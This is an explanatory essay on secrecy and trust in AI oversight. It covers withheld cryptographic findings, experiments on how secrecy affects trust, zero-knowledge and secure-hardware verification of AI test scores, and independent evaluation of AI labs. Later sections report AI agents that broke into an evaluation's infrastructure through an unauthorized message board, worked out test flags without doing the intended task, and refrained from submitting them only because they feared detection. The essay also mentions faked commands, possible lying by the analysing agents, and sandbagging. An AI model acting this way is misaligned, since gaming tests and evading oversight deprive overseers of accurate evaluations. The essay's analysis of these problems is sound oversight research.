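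The secrecy before publication worked badly. Anthropic had presented the work that month at an invitation-only meeting at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, The Wall Street Journal reports, so dozens of people may have known part of it. On 29 November Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed on one of the papers, posted a hash of its title. By the next morning someone had worked out the title, according to a timeline in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. A hash protects a long report well, but people can guess a short title and check whether its hash matches.

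**What the companies withheld.** On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office said AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but do not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that its guidance also listed several common encryption methods to find and remove, without saying that anyone had broken or weakened them. None of those methods is currently approved for those networks.

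White House officials met six companies on 3 December to discuss their safety accord, and both sides repeated the government's assessment, CNA reports. Two days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some internet encryption while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies did not name the encryption methods. They said they were not publishing their techniques or the exact dates of the discoveries, and that they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when".

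The case for withholding the techniques is strong, because banks and websites can't replace their encryption in a week. Releasing the dates is less obviously dangerous. It would show how long the companies and the government had known, and help outsiders estimate how far ahead the undisclosed models are.

Any competent cryptographer could check the lattice papers, but for the private discoveries the public had to rely on the two companies, the agencies and whoever they had briefed. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) writes that, as he understands it, the experts who knew were sworn to secrecy and risked losing access to further information if they spoke. In a short statement late on 3 December, NIST said it was still confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian notes that the statement appears to refer only to the lattice papers and names no affected methods.

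The companies and the government worked out together what to disclose, so their statements of 5 December weren't independent evidence either. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes those statements as coordinated. Both companies found weaknesses separately, which is better evidence of a real problem. But the joint statement doesn't make clear whether they found the same weaknesses, and outsiders can't judge from it how serious the weaknesses are.

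The reassurance, as worded, could also be true even if some people's messages are at risk. An attack that took a government a month of computing for each target could be immediate without being widespread. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, so someone whose messages must stay secret for ten years may be at risk even if nobody can read them today.

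The companies' new schedule for replacing their own encryption is more informative than the reassurance. They said they were moving the replacement from several years away to the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. Replacing it early is expensive, so the change suggests that they take the weaknesses seriously. The schedule also fits their claim that there is no emergency, because a company that expected an attack within weeks would not give itself six months.

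Experts tried to work out the rest from the government's hints. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used encryption software, inferred from the methods in the NSA's guidance that someone had found an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that works on ordinary computers. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, said a reliable source had told him that one of these curves, P-256, was "broken". Cryptographers use that word for much smaller weaknesses than most people imagine. On 3 December, according to thezvi, Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256. Attackers could make the same guess as the experts, so if the guess was right, leaving the curve unnamed protected little. If it was wrong, organizations may spend money replacing the wrong thing first.

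Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company was among those briefed, and he advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve methods were affected. *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) reports that he then retreated to telling people to follow the NSA's guidance. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply that week. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received a draft of the lattice research, told people that it did not affect the major cryptocurrencies. *'A complete nothingburger'* (The Block, 2026) reports that he afterwards asked why Anthropic had left that job to "random folks like me".

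The companies documented their decision to withhold information, and they could have named the affected methods. But their statement suggests that they wanted to keep attackers from using the discoveries, and nothing in it shows that they wanted to leave anyone in doubt. On this evidence, they practised secrecy rather than strategic ambiguity. The NSA's motives are harder to judge. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew of the weaknesses and had been exploiting them, but only people with access to classified information could say. The government has a process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws it finds, but he thinks the process favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption.

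On 30 November, hours before the lattice papers came out, two Democratic members of Congress, James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson, asked for a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and several agencies. The briefing could let a few elected representatives question the official account. But companies and local governments planning their own upgrades would still have to decide how much to spend based on a reassurance they could not examine. Soghoian worries that some will rush and knock important systems offline.

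## Does secrecy reduce trust among the public and experts?

Researchers have tested how secrecy affects whether people believe reassurances they can't examine, mostly with experiments about foreign policy. People tend to disapprove of a government for keeping secrets but think better of the information it keeps secret. Neither reaction is quite the same as trust. Someone may think a secret report is accurate and still not want to rely on the agency that wrote it.

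### Why secret information can seem better

*The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on how people judge information used in US foreign policy. In the first, people making recommendations about foreign political candidates gave more weight to secret information than to public information. In another, which the researchers describe in The New York Times' *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, people read two real policy papers from 1995, one from the State Department and one from the National Security Council, about whether the United States should stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. People rated the information more highly when they thought the papers were secret. They also tended to think a decision was wiser when it was based on secret information, even if the information was the same.

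Assuming that secret information is better can be reasonable. According to a summary of the research on the blog Sources and Methods (2013), it sometimes is better, especially when rivals are trying to outwit each other. But a secrecy label is a poor guide to quality if officials classify things too freely, as the Moynihan commission thought they did. People might also assume that a classified test of an AI model is more rigorous than a published one, although they know less about the classified one.

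### Secrecy and success

Myrick (2020), in *Why So Secretive?*, tested whether Americans object to secrecy itself or to the policies that governments keep secret. She ran three online experiments in November 2018, each with about 1,000 US adults. Each person read about two imaginary crises abroad. In one, for example, rebels were fighting a dictator who tortured his people, and the US government sent them either money and weapons or a small military force. The government told the American public about its operation in one crisis and kept its operation completely secret in the other.

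People rated their approval of the government's actions from 1 to 7, then rated the actions again after learning whether the operation had succeeded. The table shows how many points secrecy took off the average rating before and after people knew the outcome, and how many points success added.

| Experiment | Secrecy, before outcome | Secrecy, after outcome | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary secrecy | −0.60 | −0.16 | +1.20 |
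| 2. Ordinary secrecy, military force only | −0.57 | −0.29 | +1.21 |
| 3. Secrecy with no military advantage | −0.89 | −0.55 | +1.19 |

In the first experiment, secrecy mattered much less once people knew how the operation had turned out. On average, they rated a secret success about 4.2 and an open failure about 3.2. Myrick concludes that Americans have only a weak preference for openness in foreign policy and care much more about results.

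Participants were less forgiving in the third experiment, where they read that military experts had agreed secrecy would make no difference to the outcome. More than half of the penalty remained even after they learned the result. This suggests that people mind secrecy more when it has no purpose, though each experiment had different participants, so comparisons between experiments are less certain than comparisons within one. In the second experiment, some people also read that over 80 percent of the public opposed interfering. This lowered approval by about 0.3 points, but Myrick found no evidence that it made people object more to secrecy.

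In a later experiment, reported in *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, Myrick varied the government's reason for negotiating in secret. People generally disliked the secrecy, but they found it more acceptable when it protected sensitive information or made an agreement more likely than when the government wanted to avoid criticism at home. This suggests that Americans would mind a classified AI review less if they believed it protected test methods than if they suspected officials of avoiding scrutiny. But a government trying to avoid scrutiny can also claim to be protecting sensitive information, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether the claim is true.

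Myrick and the Travers team may both be right, because they asked about different things. A person could give a classified test result extra weight and still disapprove of officials for classifying it.

Myrick's participants learned within minutes whether the operation had worked. But if the government reviews an AI model and no disaster follows, people may not know whether the review prevented one or the model was harmless all along. They can't forgive secrecy because of a success they never see, so the larger penalties Myrick measured before participants learned the outcome may be a better guide. Her participants also all knew about the secret, whereas a deep secret can't reduce anyone's trust until they find out about it.

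### When disclosure lowers trust

Even if secrecy makes people disapprove, openness may not increase their trust. *A Cross-National Comparative Experiment on the Effect of Transparency* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues, 2013) tested the effect of openness on trust with 381 students in the Netherlands and 279 in South Korea. The Dutch students answered questions about their local government's work on air pollution, and the Koreans about their national government's work on identity theft. Some first read a website with information about the policy, while control groups read nothing. All rated the government's competence, honesty and benevolence (how much it cares about citizens) on a five-point scale.

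The researchers ran three experiments in each country, each with a different kind of disclosure. In South Korea, all three kinds could lower the rating for competence:

- A complete account of how the government had made its decision lowered it from 2.66 to 1.73.
- A balanced account of the policy, including its drawbacks, lowered it from 2.37 to 1.97.
- News that the policy had produced bad results lowered it from 2.93 to 1.87. News of good results raised it to 3.23, but only 14 students read that version, and the rise could be due to chance.

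In the Netherlands, no kind of disclosure reliably changed the rating compared with the control group. Disclosure did not make the government seem significantly more honest in either country.

Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues suggest that South Koreans accept more hierarchy and expect more of their government, so they are more disappointed to learn that it has faults. The experiments can't establish this because they differed between the two countries in topic, level of government and much else. Identity theft was a prominent problem in South Korea, with more than a million recorded cases in a decade. Some groups also had fewer than 20 students.

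The study also tested disclosure rather than secrecy. Students in the control groups had no reason to think anyone was hiding something from them. Their ratings show how people view a government they haven't just read about, which may be quite different from how they view one that refuses to answer.

A right to information may not raise trust by itself either. *Latent transparency and trust in government* reports two survey experiments in which Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin made some people aware of their rights under freedom of information law. Those people trusted government agencies no more than others did, and in some cases slightly less.

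Bad news can lower trust more than good news raises it, even among people who reason perfectly. Suppose people think there is a 70 percent chance that a team of AI reviewers is competent, and an inquiry publishes a report on the team. Such inquiries give good reports to 90 percent of competent teams and 40 percent of incompetent ones, so the chance of a good report is 75 percent. After a good report, the chance that the team is competent rises from 70 to 84 percent (63/75). After a bad one, it falls to 28 percent (7/25). Publishing the report therefore has a 75 percent chance of raising trust by 14 points and a 25 percent chance of lowering it by 42, which leaves the average at 70 percent.

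People who reason this way can't expect publication to lower their trust on average. If it repeatedly does, they were too optimistic beforehand or they overreact to bad news. An agency that people overrate therefore has the most trust to lose from publishing.

How silence affects trust depends on whether officials choose it. If they can publish good reports and withhold bad ones, people who understand this will treat silence as a bad report, much as the rival in the deterrence game learned to treat a silent state as unarmed. If a rule keeps every report secret, people learn nothing about a particular team from the silence, and trust stays at 70 percent. CAISI's halt on publishing its reviews is closer to the second case. It gives people no reason to think worse of any particular model, though they may still wonder why officials imposed it.

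### Testing the secrecy of an AI review

None of these experiments was about AI, so applying them to the review of frontier models takes some guesswork. Researchers could test this directly by telling participants that a new model had passed a government review. One group would read that the results were public, a second that officials had classified them to protect the test used in the review, and a third that officials had withheld them without giving a reason. All three groups would then rate their trust in the verdict, the reviewers and the company. If people think better of secret information, the second group might trust the verdict more than the first group does, but trust the reviewers less.

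The researchers could then tell some people in each group that the model had later helped someone carry out a cyberattack. A secret review might lose more trust than an open one after such a failure, because people would wonder whether officials had known of the danger. Myrick's results give only weak support for this, since secrecy in her experiments reduced approval about as much when the operation failed as when it succeeded.

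### What polls can show

According to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns*, 31 percent of Americans trust their government to regulate AI, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The figure comes from the annual report of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The Decoder doesn't give the question's wording or the survey's date, and both matter. People might say they don't trust the government because they think it will regulate too much or because they think it will regulate too little.

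The secrecy of the federal review probably doesn't explain the figure. The same Stanford report ranks AI models as of March 2026, so people probably answered the question before Trump signed the order creating the review in June. Americans may distrust Congress, dislike the party in power or doubt that officials understand the technology. Earlier secrecy could have contributed, but we can't separate its effect from these other causes with one percentage from one date. Comparing countries doesn't help much, since they differ in many ways besides how much their governments disclose.

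Polls can make the public seem more opposed to secrecy than it is. Myrick gives the example of a 2012 survey that asked 1,000 American adults how far the United States should go to stop Iran from producing a nuclear weapon. More of them supported military action than covert action, but some may have rejected covert action because they expected it to fail rather than because it was secret. In her own experiments, much of the objection to secrecy disappeared once people knew how an operation had turned out.

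A poll on American intelligence agencies also leaves cause and effect unclear. Busby's *Glasnost for US Intelligence* reports that less informed people, particularly younger ones, were less likely to think the agencies effective. Telling people more might improve their opinion of the agencies, or people who already admire the agencies may read more about them.

A better poll would ask the same people the same question before and after officials started or stopped publishing, and compare their answers with those of people in a country where nothing had changed. It would also ask whether they had noticed the change. Many Americans have probably never heard of CAISI, so its silence can't have affected their answers.

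### Transparency scores and safety grades

Some researchers score AI companies on what they disclose or how carefully they seem to behave, rather than asking people whom they trust. These scores can show where information is missing, but they don't measure how its absence affects trust.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of the index, scores companies out of 100 points, using 100 questions about what they make public. Some questions concern what went into a model, such as its training data and the energy used to train it. Others concern the model itself, including whether the company publishes the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat its risk tests. The rest are about how people use the model and what happens when something goes wrong.

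The researchers scored 13 companies. Seven reported on their own practices, and the researchers gathered the information for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. IBM came first with 95 points, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon were in the middle. The average was just under 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) was still reporting on this edition in October 2026.

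The fall in the average may exaggerate the decline in openness, because the researchers rewrote the questions for 2025 and added companies, such as xAI, that scored badly. But the newcomers don't account for the whole fall, since OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. The new questions also can't explain why AI21 Labs, which published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024, stopped doing so in 2025.

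A high score doesn't mean a company's models are safe, or even that outsiders can test them. Companies that prepare their own reports for the index tend to score much higher, so a score partly reflects how much effort a company puts into answering. DeepSeek lets anyone download and examine its main model, but scores below average because it discloses little about how it made the model. Publishing how much water it used in training also raises a company's score as much as naming the outsiders who tested its model before release.

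The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades how responsibly companies behave. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other technologies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The reviewers relied mostly on public documents, research and news reports, along with a survey the institute sent to the companies.

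| Company | Overall grade | Information sharing | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | B− | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | B− | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D | No |
| xAI | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | No |
| Mistral | F | D− | No |

The companies that share the most information also get the best overall grades in the index. One reason may be that careful companies have less to hide. But secrecy also lowers a company's grade directly, because information sharing is one of the six areas graded and reviewers can't give credit for safety practices they don't know about. A company with excellent secret precautions could receive the same grade as one with none, so the index can't show whether secretive companies are more dangerous.

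The two indexes also differ on particular companies. Wan and colleagues put DeepSeek in the same middle group as Anthropic and OpenAI, but the institute's reviewers graded it far below both for information sharing. The two teams probably looked for different information, and they worked in different years.

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* warns readers not to treat the grades as certificates of how safely a model performs. They are also not a survey of expert opinion. Seven reviewers chosen by one organization may not represent the field, and a reviewer could give a company a poor grade for its published plans while trusting the people who work there.

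### Why experts and the public may react differently

An expert can often use a detail that would mean nothing to most readers. Suppose a developer reports that its model answered 90 of 100 test questions correctly. If 50 of those questions had appeared in its training data and the model got all of them right, it answered only 40 of the 50 new ones correctly. An expert who knew this would estimate the model's real ability at closer to 80 percent than 90. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses the overlap between its training data and test questions.

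Experts who are denied a detail they need to assess a claim may treat the claim as unproven or work out the missing part themselves. Some cryptographers lost confidence in NIST over Dual_EC_DRBG largely because they could see how a back door might work, which few other people could have judged.

Most people would not read the details even if they were public, so they have to decide whom to believe from among sources such as company executives, officials, independent scientists and politicians they already like or dislike. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues cite research showing that people's general attitude to government affects how they see its actions. Someone who distrusts the administration may assume that a review was classified to hide a danger, while a supporter may assume that it was classified to protect the country.

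Publishing can still affect people who never read what is published. Grimmelikhuijsen, in *Linking Transparency Knowledge and Citizen Trust in Government*, suggests that openness might teach people something that changes their judgement, or might affect them more directly and emotionally, for instance by giving the impression that an agency has nothing to hide. If the second effect were strong, though, simply knowing about freedom of information rights should have raised trust more than it did.

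Secrecy may affect the public mostly through experts. Very few citizens would have read CAISI's model reviews, but researchers and journalists could have used them to tell people whether a company's claims were sound. When experts can't do this, people hear mainly from the company, the officials who reviewed its model, and outsiders who are guessing. Publishing more only partly solves the problem, because some of what governments release is too complicated even for specialists.

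Experts and the public may also start from different expectations. In Stanford's report, 73 percent of American AI experts were positive about the technology's effect on jobs, compared with 23 percent of the public. That question wasn't about secrecy, but a similar gap in what people expect from safety reviews would affect trust. Suppose reviewers announced that their tests catch 80 percent of dangerous models. This would raise trust among specialists who had expected 50 percent, but lower it among people who had assumed that the government catches nearly all of them.

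### Should institutions aim for more trust?

An agency can gain people's trust without becoming more open or more competent. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) reports two survey experiments on the effects of officials anonymously revealing part of a secret. The hints could increase support for using military force, because people took them as a sign that the policy would succeed. A government could similarly reassure people about AI by having officials anonymously tell reporters how thorough its tests are. Nobody could check these claims, and people might trust the tests more without having any better reason to.

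Such trust can be dangerous. When the Atomic Energy Commission told the people of St. George that the radioactivity was not harmful, those who believed it had less reason to protect themselves. Distrust can also do harm, since people may ignore a true warning from an agency that misled them before.

Disclosure is more useful if it helps people trust good institutions more than bad ones. In the AI reviewer example, people who see no report trust every team equally, at 70 percent. If the inquiry publishes its reports, average trust rises to about 78 percent for competent teams and falls to about 50 percent for incompetent ones. Average trust across all teams stays at 70 percent. A pollster who asked only whether people trusted AI reviewers would find no change, even though people had become much better at telling competent teams from incompetent ones.

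The Dutch students behaved a little like this. Those who read nothing about their local government's results rated its competence at 3.15, compared with 3.23 for those who read about good results and 3.07 for those who read about bad ones. The differences are tiny, but disclosure made the ratings depend on performance without changing their average. In South Korea the ratings also followed performance, but bad news lowered them far more than good news raised them. Officials there would have had a strong reason to publish nothing, whether or not they deserved trust.

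## Can outsiders verify a claim without seeing the secret?

An institution can sometimes prove a fact about a secret without publishing it. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without telling them anything else. Most such proofs concern digital data, but physicists have also designed one for nuclear warheads.

### Comparing warheads without looking inside

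Suppose a treaty requires a country to dismantle warheads that it keeps in storage. An inspector needs to know that each container holds a real warhead, not a fake that lets the owner keep the plutonium. An image of the inside would show this but also reveal the design. The usual proposal is an information barrier, a machine that makes the measurement and shows only a green or red light. Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that such machines are hard to trust, because the owner must be sure that the machine leaks nothing and the inspector must be sure that the owner hasn't tampered with it.

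*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by the same three researchers, describes a method that avoids measuring the secret. The owner fires neutrons through the warhead at an array of detectors, each of which counts the neutrons that reach it. Before the inspection, the owner secretly sets each detector's starting count so that a genuine warhead will bring every detector to the same total.

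Suppose one detector would count 1,200 neutrons behind a genuine warhead, and the agreed total is 5,000. The owner preloads the detector with 3,800 counts. A genuine warhead then brings this detector, like all the others, to about 5,000, so the inspector sees a uniform picture whatever the design. A fake that lets 1,500 neutrons through brings the total to 5,300. Counts like these vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about the square root of the total, here about 71, so the fake's count is about four standard deviations too high.

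The chance variation in the counts doesn't reveal the design either. The owner preloads a detector by exposing it to neutrons, so the preload varies too, and the total has a standard deviation of about 71 for any design. If the owner could preload exactly 3,800, only the other 1,200 counts would vary, with a standard deviation of about 35, and an inspector who saw enough repeated measurements could calculate the 1,200 from that.

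An owner with a fake could still cheat by preloading an array with 3,500, so that the fake brings the total to 5,000. To prevent this, the inspector also measures a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. The owner prepares two arrays, and the inspector chooses at random which one to use on which warhead. If the owner has prepared one array for the fake, there is an even chance that the inspector uses it on the reference warhead instead. The totals are then 4,700 for the reference and 5,300 for the fake, instead of 5,000 for both. An owner who cheats has a one in 32 chance of passing five rounds. In slides by Glaser (2015), the inspector's confidence is 50 percent after one round and 95 percent after five.

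*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes a laboratory test of the idea. The researchers hid test patterns instead of warheads under a hood and used seven detectors that record neutrons as bubbles, without electronics that someone could rig. The agreed total over ten repetitions was 1,191 counts, and the results matched their simulations well. Chance variation at that total is about 3 percent, compared with 1.4 percent at 5,000, so a real inspection would need longer measurements to catch small differences.

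The test works only if the reference warhead is real, because if it is a fake, identical fakes will pass. Inspectors might take the reference warhead from a randomly chosen missile on active duty, since a country would be unlikely to arm those missiles with fakes.

### Proving an AI model's score

An AI developer might want to prove how its model scored on a hacking test without handing over the model. The developer would first publish a commitment to the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training. Like a hash, the commitment ties the developer to those parameters without revealing them. A tester then supplies the questions, and the developer runs the model on them and publishes the score with a proof that the score came from the committed model.

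The proof relies on random checks. Software turns the model's additions and multiplications into curves. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if two lines agree at a point picked at random from a billion, they are almost certainly the same line. More complicated curves can cross more often, but still at only a tiny share of the points. A developer that altered one step of the calculation would get a different curve, and a random check would almost certainly expose it. Random numbers mixed into the curves keep the parameters hidden.

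Producing such a proof takes far more computing than running the model. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang reported proving one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes per question, a test of 1,000 short questions would take more than ten days. Newer methods and chips have probably reduced the time, but frontier models are probably much larger, and in the most important tests a model works for hours on a single task.

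A valid proof can still mislead. A developer could commit to ten versions of a model and announce only the best result, unless it has to name one version before it sees the questions. It could also train the model to fail hacking tests, and the proof of the low score would still be valid. Another problem is that the developer has to see the questions because it runs the test. That would be unacceptable to a government that classifies its benchmark, as the United States does.

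### Running the test inside a sealed chip

Secure hardware can protect the model and the questions at once. Some processors have a sealed area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The developer loads its encrypted model and the tester loads encrypted questions, along with a scoring program that both have examined. The chip runs the program and releases only the score. It also uses a key that the manufacturer built into it to sign a statement of which program and model it used. This is an information barrier for AI, and as with other information barriers, the difficulty is that both sides have to trust the machine.

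Verifying a claim with a chip's secure mode takes much less computation than a mathematical proof. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues tested Nvidia's H100 chips in 2024 and found that the secure mode slowed most language model queries by less than 7 percent and barely slowed the largest models.

This method is vulnerable because the developer usually has the chip in its own building. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device costing less than $1,000, placed between a processor and its memory. They recovered secret keys from the secure areas of Intel and AMD processors, including, in some cases, the keys that sign the statements. A developer with a signing key could sign a false score. Inspectors could guard against this by sealing the machine or keeping it somewhere neutral. They would also have to trust the manufacturer, and the Chinese government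 might not trust an American chip company to vouch for an American model.

### Watching the computers

A developer decides which model to submit to either of these tests. Monitoring how chips are used does not depend on that choice, so it might reveal a model the developer never mentioned.

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes one version. Inspectors keep a register of specialized AI chips. Each chip occasionally logs a fingerprint of the parameters it is working on, and the developer keeps a record of every large training run. The inspectors collect logs from a random sample of chips and check that each fingerprint belongs to a declared run. To test the record, they repeat short stretches of the training and check whether they get the same parameters. Matching results show that the sampled chips did the work the developer declared. If the inspectors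 run these checks on computers the developer trusts, they don't have to take away the model or its training data.

Inspectors need to check only a small sample of chips. Suppose a developer secretly uses 1 percent of its chips for an undeclared run. Inspectors who check 300 chips at random would have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of picking at least one of those chips, and the chance is almost the same whether the developer has 30,000 chips or 300,000. Shavit designed the logging to slow training very little, so repeating the training would account for much of the cost of verification. Repeating 1 percent of a run that used $500 million of computing would cost about $5 million.

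A developer could evade the inspectors by using smuggled, unregistered chips, or by keeping a training run below the size it must declare. Better training methods make evasion easier because they reduce the computing needed for a given ability. Repeating a training run also rarely gives exactly the same numbers, because different machines round differently, so inspectors have to tolerate small discrepancies, and a careful cheat might hide changes among them.

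### Gaps that no proof closes

A proof can show that a score is genuine without showing that the test was good. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said it is very hard to make results meaningful outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, added that evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems grow more complex.

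The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how a score can mislead. OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which a model proves its success by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents worked out how to calculate the flags without doing the hacking, and could have submitted them for a perfect score. They held back only because they wrongly believed that OpenAI's scoring program would read their transcripts and disqualify them. A mathematical proof of that perfect score would have been valid, but the score would not have measured hacking skill. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks are impossible by the intended method, so even an honest score would be hard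 to interpret.

The tested model may also differ from the one people use. One of the models in the same evaluation was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public, but OpenAI had switched off its filters that block hacking requests. That makes sense for measuring what a model can do, but the result doesn't describe what customers get. A company could also test a model with its filters on and later remove them for some customers. Secure chips could sign every answer to show which model produced it, but a company can change how a model behaves without changing its parameters, by giving it new instructions or tools.

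A proof about one model also cannot show that there are no others. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were running an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Outsiders would have learned nothing about that model from a proof about GPT-5.6 Sol. Similarly, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that its conclusions about a February 2026 report from Anthropic cover Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but not Claude Mythos Preview. Nuclear inspectors had the same problem when they checked whether South Africa's list of sites was complete. Inspectors can reduce this problem by monitoring chips, but only the chips they know about.

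### What METR saw at OpenAI

People working inside a company can question the test, compare the tested system with the one in use, and ask what other models exist. Everyone else then has to trust those people, who must themselves trust much of what the company shows them.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unauthorized message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. The investigators also talked at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the scoring program worked.

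The first set of about 285 transcripts was too narrow, because OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out the limits of their data, OpenAI invited them back and provided a broader set. The investigators then chose 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had written them, and concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board.

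This check makes it unlikely that OpenAI left out many of the agents that used the board. Inventing a thousand very long transcripts that fit the messages would also have been hard in a few weeks. But the investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they relied on its word that nobody had edited the transcripts. At least 7 percent of the transcripts also contained commands that the agents had faked, though the fakes that METR found were small experiments and easy to spot.

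The investigators had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to describe the attackers' behaviour too charitably. METR says it can't rule out that the agents lied. It also could not run the internal model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

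The two sides had agreed beforehand on seven questions, which did not include how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in went, or whether it was part of a wider pattern. METR also did not check OpenAI's own report on the incident. A reader who hears that independent experts investigated might assume they covered all of this.

OpenAI also had considerable control over publication. METR could describe the general terms of the arrangement, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. METR's private report to OpenAI had more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. A harsh report might discourage companies from inviting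 researchers in again, and METR admits that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has more experience of checking a company's written argument that its models are safe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Anthropic published METR's review alongside the report. METR (2026) reviewed two successive drafts of a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, and saw an unredacted version. It expected the public version to match the second draft in content, and promised to update its review if any change affected its opinion. This promise makes it harder for a company to win approval for one document and publish another.

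METR's approval of a company's claims is more informative because METR sometimes disagrees. In May 2026, METR wrote that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

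METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It gives METR's main conclusions about the risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. The transparency-security trade-off therefore applies to commercial rivals as well as armies. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

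METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine it. The redactions are a bigger problem for readers here, because another expert who saw the same evidence might reach a different conclusion. METR could publish hashes of the redacted passages, as Anthropic did with its unreleased flaw reports, but that would not help anyone judge the conclusions now.

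### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made the same promise. That month both companies also signed the White House accord, which calls for outside auditors. But a company can promise access without settling who may publish what.

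Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications. The companies worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this account did not describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

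Under terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. They can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of how its models are built, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. By contrast, UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish the results.

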